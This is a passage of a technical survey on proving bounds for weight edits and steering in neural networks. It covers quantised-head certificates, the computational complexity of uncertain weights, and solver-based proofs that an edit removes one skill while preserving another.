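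Andric tested a real edit by multiplying the output of one part of TinyLlama's block 15 by 0.33, which has the same effect as shrinking one layer's weights by that factor. The model then refused three of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered the harmless ones. The edit changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final internal values by up to 42.23, so the later blocks amplified the change about tenfold. The guarantee for these figures covers only the listed prompts, and running the edited model on those prompts shows the change without any theorem.

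*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) certifies many edits at once. Its method covers the output head, the last layer of a language model, which computes a score for every possible next word. The weights are quantised, meaning each can take only a few values, such as 1 and −1.

The method starts with the gap between the top word's score and each rival's score. For every weight that may change, it multiplies the largest permitted change by the largest value of the corresponding input to the head. The sum of these products over a word's editable weights is the most that the word's score can move. If the top word's sum plus the rival's sum is less than the gap, no combination of edits can reverse their order. If this holds for every rival and every text, all combinations are safe.

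Suppose the gap is 1 and no input to the head exceeds 0.1. Changing a weight from 1 to −1 then moves a score by at most 0.2. Two such changes for the top word and two for the rival can shrink the gap by at most 0.8, so they are safe in any combination. A third change for the rival would raise that bound to 1, and the certificate would no longer hold.

| Model | Weights free to change | Texts tested | Guarantee |
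|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,623 | 23,735 listed texts | No prediction changes |
| OLMoE (7 billion parameters) | 27,550 | 8,192 new texts | Risk of at most 0.22% or 0.26% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 21,874 | 8,192 new texts | Risk of at most 0.12% or 0.29% |

The risk is the probability that some permitted combination changes a prediction on a new text. The two figures are for two levels of precision in the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier words. Compressing the cache more changes the head's inputs and can narrow the gaps. In GPT-2, 38,783 of the 50,623 weights remained safe to change at all five levels tested.

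These edits can be large enough to reverse a weight's sign or set it to zero. They are safe because of the size of the inputs they act on and the gaps between the scores. Eamaz and Soltanalian also compared their method with simpler ways of choosing which weights to free in SmolLM2, with the risk limited to 1%. Their method allowed 32,768 weights to change. A rule based on how strongly each weight affects the scores allowed 1,024, and choosing weights by magnitude failed at every number they tested.

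The certificate guarantees that the model's top choice stays the same, but the underlying scores can change. For OLMoE, a separate bound limits the average increase in prediction error to 0.0233 nats per word fragment (one nat is about 1.44 bits). All the layers before the head stay fixed, so there are none of the products of unknown weights that loosen the other bounds.

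## 2026: how hard exact bounds are when many weights may change

Two results from 2026 help to explain why no one has replaced these loose bounds with an exact method that is always fast.

### From linear programs to products of unknowns

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how fast the computation needed to answer them grows with problem size. We can turn finding a bound into such a question by setting a threshold and asking, for example, whether any permitted weight change can move this output by more than 0.4.

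P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If only one layer changes, the inputs come from a given list and no unit switches, then finding the exact bound is a linear program and therefore in P.

Suppose the weights are fixed and the input may lie anywhere in a box. Whether the output can exceed a threshold is then a question in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An activation pattern can serve as the proof, because a linear program can find a suitable input with that pattern, but finding the right pattern is hard. Sälzer and Lange proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that questions of this kind are NP-complete, meaning as hard as any in NP, even for networks with just one layer. The opposite question, whether the output stays below the threshold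 for every input, is complete for co-NP, the class in which every "no" has a short proof. Mixed-integer solvers can handle both questions.

If unknown weights in different layers multiply each other, the conditions become polynomial equations. The complexity class for these is the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines it through the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class resembles NP, except that the proof of a "yes" may use real numbers with infinitely many digits. Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, since the equation p(1 − p) = 0 forces p to be 0 or 1. The complementary class, ∀ℝ, covers problems of deciding whether a condition holds for all real values.

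| Unknowns | Conditions | Class | Proof of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer's weights, at listed inputs, with a fixed pattern | Linear | P | None needed |
| The input, or one layer's weights at one input, with units that can switch | Linear, with on/off choices | NP | An activation pattern |
| Weights in two or more layers, some acting on several connections | Polynomial | ∃ℝ | Real-valued weights |
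| Weights in several layers that must work for every input in a set | Polynomial, "for every input" | ∃∀ℝ | Real-valued weights and a check of all the inputs |

Nobody has proved that NP and ∃ℝ differ. Schaefer and colleagues write that they could still coincide, although most researchers consider it unlikely. In October, Meiburg (2026) released an AI-written proof, in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, that places ∃ℝ inside the counting hierarchy, a class of problems that a computer could solve if it could efficiently count solutions several times over. The previous limit was PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. OpenAI published a similar proof the same month, among hundreds of others, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, observes that none of these proofs brings P versus NP any closer to an answer.

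### Wurm's theorem

In September 2026 Wurm classified the problem of uncertain weights. Each weight may vary within its own range around its trained value, and the question is whether some permitted weights and input produce an output in a given "bad" set. The definition distinguishes weights from connections because many connections may share one weight. A convolutional layer, for example, applies the same few weights at every position in an image.

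Wurm proved that this question is ∃ℝ-complete, even if no weight acts on more than two connections and the network contains no ReLU. If every unit passes on its input unchanged and the weights are fixed, the network is an affine function and linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time. With uncertain weights, the problem becomes ∃ℝ-complete for the same network. The difficulty comes from multiplying a weight by a value that depends on other unknown weights, not from on/off states.

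For a network with P weights, the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when no weight may move by more than 1/P^c, for any fixed power c. With 1,000 weights and c = 2, that limit is one millionth.

Certification means deciding whether all permitted weights and inputs give a safe output. For ReLU networks, this problem is ∀ℝ-complete even when "safe" only means that a single output is positive.

### How weights encode equations

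The proof starts from a problem already known to be ∃ℝ-complete. It has unknown numbers, each in a given interval between 1/2 and 2, and equations of just two forms: a + b = c and ab = 1. These are enough to express multiplication. Since 1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x), inverses and sums yield squares, and squares yield products through 2ab = (a + b)² − a² − b². (Some rescaling keeps all the numbers in range.)

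Wurm turns such a system into a network as follows.

1. Fix the input at 1. For each unknown a, add a unit that receives the input through a weight with the same range as a. The unit's output is then the value of a.
2. For each equation a + b = c, require the corresponding outputs to satisfy it. This is a linear condition on the outputs.
3. For each equation ab = 1, add a weight q that acts on two connections. One runs from the input to a new unit, which outputs q. The other runs from the unit for a to a second new unit, which outputs qa. Require the first to equal b and the second to equal 1.

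Permitted weights that meet all the output conditions exist if and only if the equations have a solution. For example, the equations a + a = b and ab = 1 imply 2a² = 1. The only weights that work are a = 1/√2 (about 0.707) and b = q = √2 (about 1.414), so a list of finite decimals can't exactly prove that suitable weights exist. A square root is easy to describe in other ways, but larger systems can have solutions with no known short description.

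The third step depends on the two connections sharing a weight. If they had separate weights q and r, the conditions would be r = b and qa = 1, which don't relate a to b. In the example, a = 0.6, b = r = 1.2 and q = 1/0.6 would meet every condition, although ab is only 0.72.

All the values in this network are positive, so replacing every unit with a ReLU changes nothing. For certification, Wurm adds units that compute the absolute error in each equation, |d| = ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d). The sum of these absolute errors is positive for all permitted weights exactly when the equations have no solution.

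### Consequences for integer programs and repair

The mixed-integer linear program used to certify a network against uncertain inputs cannot be extended to weight changes by adding the weights as variables, because this produces products of unknowns, which a linear program cannot contain. Wurm points out that no reformulation as a mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size can work in general unless NP = ∃ℝ, because it would put an ∃ℝ-complete problem in NP.

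The same jump occurs in robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that remain acceptable under every outcome in a given range. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (Poss, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the basic continuous problem is in P when the range is fixed, but ∃ℝ-complete when the range depends on the decision. If the decisions must be whole numbers within fixed limits, the problem with a decision-dependent range is only NP-complete.

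Weights stored in a computer are similar to whole numbers, because each has a limited number of bits. If every weight must come from a finite list, a proof can include the chosen weights, and the question about bad outputs is in NP again. In the example above, a = 0.707 and b = q = 1.414 satisfy the first equation exactly and miss the second by 0.0003, so they would pass if a small tolerance were allowed. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it does not show that computing a bound to a few decimal places is equally hard.

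Wurm also considers repair, defined as changing at most k weights so that the outputs meet a requirement for every input in a set. With continuous weights, the problem lies in ∃∀ℝ, one level above ∃ℝ, because the same weights must work for every input. With weights from a finite grid, it lies in the corresponding class one level above NP. Wurm conjectures that repair is complete for these classes. A tool that searches over continuous weights and then rounds them therefore switches from one problem to the other, and the rounded weights need to be checked again.

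The network in the proof has a single fixed input, so finding weights that give the required output at even one input is ∃ℝ-hard when shared weights in two layers may change. When only one layer may change and the activation pattern is fixed, this repair task is a linear program, even with hundreds of inputs.

### Networks without shared weights

Wurm leaves open the complexity of the case where every weight has its own range in an ordinary fully connected network, in which each weight acts on one connection. This case appears to be in NP, because *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020), which Wurm does not cite, encodes a ReLU network with a range for every weight as a mixed-integer program of polynomial size.

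The encoding removes the weights from the problem by treating each product of a weight and its input as an unknown. If a unit receives a nonnegative value x through a weight between l and u, the product can be any number from lx to ux. These limits are linear in x because l and u are known. Any products within the limits correspond to some permitted weights, because each weight has to produce only one product at a time.

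In the earlier chain of two weights between 0.9 and 1.1, the hidden unit's output h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the final output lies between 0.9h and 1.1h. These bounds give the exact range. The method works in every later layer because ReLU outputs are never negative. A network input that can have either sign needs one more on/off variable. When every layer may change, adding the original network to the program with the same input gives the exact largest output change.

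This encoding fails when the same weights must satisfy conditions at several inputs, because each weight then produces one product per input and those products depend on each other. The difficulty of shared weights therefore returns when repairing a list of inputs, or when changing the outputs at some inputs while protecting those at others. A limit on the total weight change also rules out the encoding, because it links the weights.

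The program can still be slow to solve even though it is in NP. The solver did not finish on the full ACAS Xu network, even with fixed weights, so Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal merged the network's units into a few groups.

Wurm also lists a single uncertain weight as an open case. The encoding seems to cover this case too if the weight acts on only one connection. A single weight that acts on many connections, such as a faulty stored value in a convolutional layer, remains unclassified.

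### Random noise on the weights

Worst-case networks can depend on exact coincidences between weights, and a little random noise might destroy those coincidences. Similarly, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear programs, can take exponential time on specially built problems, but it is fast on average after small random changes to any problem. This result comes from smoothed analysis, which takes the worst starting problem and averages only over the noise.

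In July 2026, Soltanalian's *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* proved that no sound and complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every ReLU network with random noise in its parameters, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP quickly. The result holds for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005.

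The proof turns a logical formula into a network with four ReLUs for each clause, where a clause is a condition that at least one of three statements is true. The network's largest output is one third of the greatest number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses are false whichever statements are true. For 960 clauses, the largest output is 320 in the first case and at most 288 in the second, so a threshold of 304 separates them with a margin of 16 on each side.

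Noise in the weights would have to move an output by at least 16 to change the verifier's answer. Soltanalian bounds the effect of this noise for any activation pattern, and in this example the bound averages less than 9. The chance of a changed answer is below e^(−m/8), so a fast verifier for noisy networks would also solve the logical problem. Verification stays hard here because the small weight changes keep the outputs close.

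The margin has to grow with the network. In an experiment with a fixed margin, the noise level at which the bound protected the answer half the time fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as the network grew 128-fold. When the margin grew in proportion to the network, that noise level hardly changed.

In Soltanalian's problem, the noise is random and occurs once, after which the verifier has the new weights and must consider only the inputs, whereas in Wurm's the weights are unknown and the answer depends on the worst permitted choice of them. Both theorems concern specially built networks, so neither can be used to predict how long a solver will take on a typical trained network.

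### Choosing between exact methods and relaxations

If an edit can stay within one layer, computing an exact bound at listed inputs takes little compute as long as no unit switches, and a mixed-integer program can handle a moderate number of units that do switch. This is a strong reason to restrict an edit to one layer when the side effects need a tight guarantee. However, some of the repair experiments showed that the restriction can increase the damage, so the exact bound may be large.

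For small fully connected networks, the encoding without weights is an exact alternative when all layers change, provided each weight has its own range and the bound covers one input at a time. Convolutional networks and transformers reuse their weights at many positions, so changes to several of their layers usually require a sound relaxation, which may reject a safe budget. Splitting the weight ranges and bounding each part separately can reduce these errors, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of weights split.

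The hardness theorems do not explain how loose today's relaxations are. Weng and colleagues certified much smaller budgets for earlier layers, even though they changed only one layer at a time and so had no products of unknown weights. Better relaxations could raise those budgets without contradicting either theorem.

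## 2026: proofs about edits to a network's circuits

Interpretability researchers try to find the group of units, called a circuit, that produces a particular behaviour. They often edit a circuit to see what it does or to remove an unwanted skill. They may switch units off, set weights to zero, or add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the values inside the network. Then they test the edited network on examples.

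An edit that passes careful tests can still fail on other inputs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the strongest effect that kept the loss on three benchmarks within a limit. On new questions, only 37.5% of the choices still changed the behaviour and respected a limit of one percentage point, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Some of these edits also damaged abilities that the three benchmarks do not measure. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a similar problem with edits meant to erase knowledge. Good results on ordinary questions did not guarantee that the knowledge stayed hidden under adversarial prompts.

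*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, October 2026) replaces the tests with proofs that, in small networks, an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a region.

### Claims, edits and the certified radius

The basic network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output per skill. A skill is present at an input if its output is positive there. An edit removes skill A from a box of inputs if A's output is at most zero everywhere in the box. It preserves skill B if B's output stays positive throughout one region where B should be present and at most zero throughout another where B should be absent.

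All three kinds of edit change weights or biases. Switching off a unit sets its incoming weights and bias to zero, and steering adds a number to each unit's bias. The edited weights are known, so the input is the only unknown, which avoids the products of unknowns that make Wurm's problem hard.

Uddin and colleagues pass the edited network to Z3, the logic solver that Sotoudeh and Thakur tried in 2019. They write every weight as an exact fraction and every ReLU as two cases, on and off. To prove removal, they use Z3 to search for an input in the box where A's output is positive. Z3 either returns such an input as a counterexample or proves that none exists, which means the edit has removed the skill from the whole box. The method is sound and complete, but each ReLU can double the number of combinations of cases.

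The proofs apply to exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Uddin and colleagues estimate the rounding error at about 10^−13 for their models, and they repeated the main proofs for their simplest model with a safety margin of 10^−9.

The certified radius of a claim is the largest ε for which the claim still holds after every side of its original box moves outwards by ε. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(0.5 − x), and the claim is that its output is positive for x between 0 and 0.2. The output is positive whenever x is below 0.5, so the radius is 0.3. A bisection finds the radius by using Z3 to check the claim on larger and smaller boxes. Locating a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes at most 12 checks.

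### From exact proofs to bound propagation

A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Uddin and colleagues built a tiny transformer that stays piecewise linear because it uses thresholds instead of the usual softmax. It reads six tokens, each with an embedding of eight numbers. They wanted a proof that would hold for every possible sequence of tokens and any small amount of noise added to the embeddings.

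Treating each token as a separate case took too long at every size tried, so the proofs instead let each position hold any weighted average of the token embeddings. This relaxation includes many inputs that correspond to no text, but it also includes every real sequence, so a proof for all the inputs covers the real ones. The relaxation worked only for very small models. In a version with one attention head, a query with noise took 230 seconds for embeddings of eight numbers and exceeded the five-minute limit for embeddings of twelve. With eight tokens instead of six, the relaxation was too loose to settle the claim.

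Ordinary transformers also contain operations that linear arithmetic cannot express exactly. Softmax uses exponentials and division, and attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain how verifiers enclose such a product between planes. If q is at least q₁ and k is at most k₂, then (q − q₁)(k₂ − k) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

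qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂

which is linear in q and k. Similar inequalities replace the other nonlinear steps, and the program carries the resulting bounds through the network. This is bound propagation, the kind of linear relaxation that Weng and colleagues had adapted to weight changes.

Uddin and colleagues applied bound propagation to a two-layer softmax transformer with embeddings of 64 numbers. The noise had 448 dimensions, about nine times as many as their exact method could handle. Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, so the radius it certifies may be smaller than the true one. They also ran an attack, which searches for noise that breaks the claim, to get an upper limit on the true radius.

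| Claim about the edited softmax transformer | Certified radius | Radius at which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A is gone | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| Skill B is preserved, first claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Skill B is preserved, second claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

The true radius for removal lies between 0.0091 and 0.03, and the ranges for preservation are wider. On a two-input ReLU network, where both methods work, bound propagation gave the same radii as Z3, but that network has no softmax. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how much the softmax step alone can weaken the bounds. For small image classifiers with attention, standard bound propagation certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images at one noise level. Replacing its softmax relaxation with the tightest bound that the attention-score ranges allow raised this to 77.8%. Much of the gap in the table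 may therefore come from the method rather than from any weakness in the edit.

The edit in the softmax transformer was also less precise than the others. Uddin and colleagues could not find a separate circuit for skill A there, so they blocked attention at certain positions instead.

### How an output changes with the steering dose

For a network with one hidden layer, the effect of steering follows from the same argument as the effect of any change to one layer. Let z_j be the input to unit j, w_j its weight to the output, and v_j its entry in the steering vector. A dose s changes the unit's input to z_j + s v_j, so the output changes by the sum over all units of

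w_j × (ReLU(z_j + s v_j) − ReLU(z_j))

Until a unit switches on or off, each unit that is on contributes s w_j v_j to the output change, and each unit that is off contributes nothing. The output change is therefore sκ, where the constant κ is the sum of w_j v_j over the units that are on. This is the formula JΔ when only the biases change.

As the dose grows, each unit's input moves steadily in one direction and can cross zero only once, so the output is piecewise linear in the dose, with at most one bend for each steered unit. The dose at the first bend can vary with the network's input, because κ and the distance to the first switch both depend on that input.

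Take N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and let steering lower the first unit's input by s and raise the second's by s. At x = 0.75 the output is

−ReLU(0.75 − s) + ReLU(s − 0.25)

The output starts at −0.75 and rises with slope 1, since only the first unit is on. At s = 0.25 the second unit switches on and the slope doubles. At s = 0.75 the first unit switches off and the slope returns to 1. Someone who extrapolated from small values of s would expect −0.05 at s = 0.7, but the true output is 0.4. If a positive output meant that an unwanted skill was present, the extrapolation would miss it.

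A larger dose can also undo a removal. In an example by Uddin and colleagues, three units receive the constant inputs 1, 2 and 3, and steering lowers each input by s. Skill A's output is

−1 + 4 ReLU(1 − s) − 4 ReLU(2 − s) + 2 ReLU(3 − s)

| Dose s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for skill A | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A dose of 1 removes the skill, but a dose of 2 restores it. Between these doses the first unit is already off, and steering mainly weakens the second unit, which had been lowering the output. A larger dose cannot restore the skill if every suppressed unit has a nonnegative weight to skill A's output. Once the dose exceeds the largest input any of the units can receive, suppressing them has exactly the same effect as switching them off.

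The same formula gives the side effects on skill B. If no steered unit feeds B's output, B does not change at any dose. If κ for B is negative at some input, the output there falls in proportion to the dose until a unit switches, and may reach zero first. In one two-input network, Uddin and colleagues used a common steering vector, the difference between average activations with and without the skill. B's certified radius fell from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at dose 4 and 0.0656 at dose 16, and at higher doses the edit broke the skill. The almost linear fall in the radius was measured, not proved, because the theorem describes the output at a single input.

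Switching off A's circuit in that network left B's radius at 0.0996. Uddin and colleagues conclude that such targeted edits avoid side effects, but in their results this depends on the circuit. In the threshold transformer, switching off one attention head and three other units reduced B's radius from 0.034 to 0.013. That edit still preserved B, whereas no dose of steering they tried both removed A and preserved B.

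The theorem does not cover deeper networks, where later units can switch too. Language models also convert their output scores into probabilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies a simplified model whose scores are linear in the dose at every strength. The probability of most words still rises to a peak and then falls, because it depends on all the other scores. Experiments on eleven language models showed similar behaviour.

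### Why passing tests cannot prove removal

Suppose a tester can see a network's outputs but not its weights, and checks finitely many inputs. Uddin and colleagues prove that a skill can always survive between them. Their construction needs only three ReLUs:

β × (ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w))

This function is zero up to c − w, rises to a peak of βw at c, falls back to zero at c + w, and stays there because the three slopes cancel. If the tester checks x = 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, we can choose c = 0.505, w = 0.004 and β = 1,000, which gives a bump of height 4 between two neighbouring tests. After we subtract 2, the output is −2 at every tested input but positive between 0.503 and 0.507. If the network has several inputs, the bump can depend on the first input alone, as long as it avoids the first coordinate of every test.

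Choosing each test input based on earlier results does not help. If a deterministic procedure of this kind ever approves a successful edit, it will also approve a failed one. Once it has approved a network that lost the skill, a bump can be added to that network that is zero at every input the procedure checked and high enough elsewhere to bring the skill back. The procedure gets the same results on the new network, so it checks the same inputs and approves it too.

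The proof relies on being able to make the bump as steep as necessary. If the tester knew that the output's slope never exceeded 400, a result of −2 at every test would rule out a positive output in between, because the output could rise by at most 400 × 0.005 = 2. But the tester would have to derive the slope limit from the weights, and in many dimensions the grid would need far too many points.

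The theorem does not cover random tests, which can bound the size of any surviving pocket of failures. If 2 million random inputs all miss the pocket, it occupies less than 1.5 millionths of the region, with 95% confidence. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops statistical guarantees of this kind for experiments that alter a network's internal values. These guarantees suit average behaviour, but not cases where someone deliberately searches for a failure, because those inputs are not chosen at random.

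Uddin and colleagues built a two-input network to show that tests can miss a failed edit. The edit was meant to remove skill A and preserve skill B, and it passed all 40,401 tests on a grid and 300 random tests. Z3 proved that the edit preserved skill B, but it also found an input where skill A survived. That input lay in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

They then looked for the same failure in networks not designed to deceive. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, they found three edits that passed a full grid, 1,000 random tests and the checks on skill B, although skill A survived. In each case, it survived in a pocket that another 2 million random inputs also missed. They found no such edit among 160 networks with two or three inputs. Ordinary training can therefore produce the problem, but these networks were tiny, so the counts are weak evidence of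 how often it occurs in large ones.

### Output change and the loss of a skill

Most of the bounds in earlier sections limit how far an output can move. Such a limit can prove that a skill survives an edit. For example, if B's output is at least 0.5 throughout a region and the edit moves it by at most 0.3, the output stays positive. But an upper limit on movement cannot prove that a skill was removed, because an edit that does nothing also satisfies it. If A's output was 3, removal requires it to fall by at least 3, so the proof needs a guaranteed minimum change or a bound on the new output itself.

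BlockCert's certificates record how much a transformer's internal values changed on listed prompts. Uddin and colleagues object that a skill may survive a large change, while a small change may destroy another skill whose output was close to zero.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) found a similar divide between proving that two networks' outputs differ by less than a set amount and proving that the networks always choose the same class. Both problems are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Bounding the difference layer by layer sped up the first kind of proof by a median factor of more than 10 in eight of nine comparisons, but did not help with the second, which also depends on the gaps between each network's scores.

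Other researchers use verifiers to check explanations of a network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's outputs stay close to the whole network's throughout a continuous region while everything outside the circuit is fixed at constant values. This bounds the output change from switching off the rest of the network, so it can support a claim that an edit preserves behavior, but not a claim that it removes behavior. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proves that a circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2 chooses the right mark on 1,280 listed prompts. Somani had to rebuild parts of the model to make the proof possible.

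An edit that provably removes a skill may still leave information about it in the network. Uddin and colleagues gave Z3 two copies of the edited network whose inputs differed only in the feature behind the skill, and found the largest possible difference in A's output. In one network, the edit reduced this difference from 22 to less than 0.001. In another, the difference fell only from 63 to 10, although the edit had provably removed the skill. A's output there was never positive, but it still depended strongly on the feature, so a later change to the output's bias might bring the skill back.

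### Small networks, exact skills and embedding noise

Even the softmax transformer, the largest network in these proofs, is far smaller than a working language model. The skills also have exact definitions, which a solver needs in order to have a precise condition to check. One skill is telling whether a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks, and another is finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 5. Most harmful abilities, such as giving dangerous advice, have no such definition, and people may disagree about whether a particular answer counts as dangerous.

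The softmax transformer's certified radius measures noise in the embeddings rather than changes in wording. Replacing one token with another moves its embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this kind of mismatch the embedding gap, and point out that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to real sentences. The exact proofs for the threshold transformer avoid this problem by covering every sequence of tokens the model can read, which is possible only because its inputs are six tokens long.
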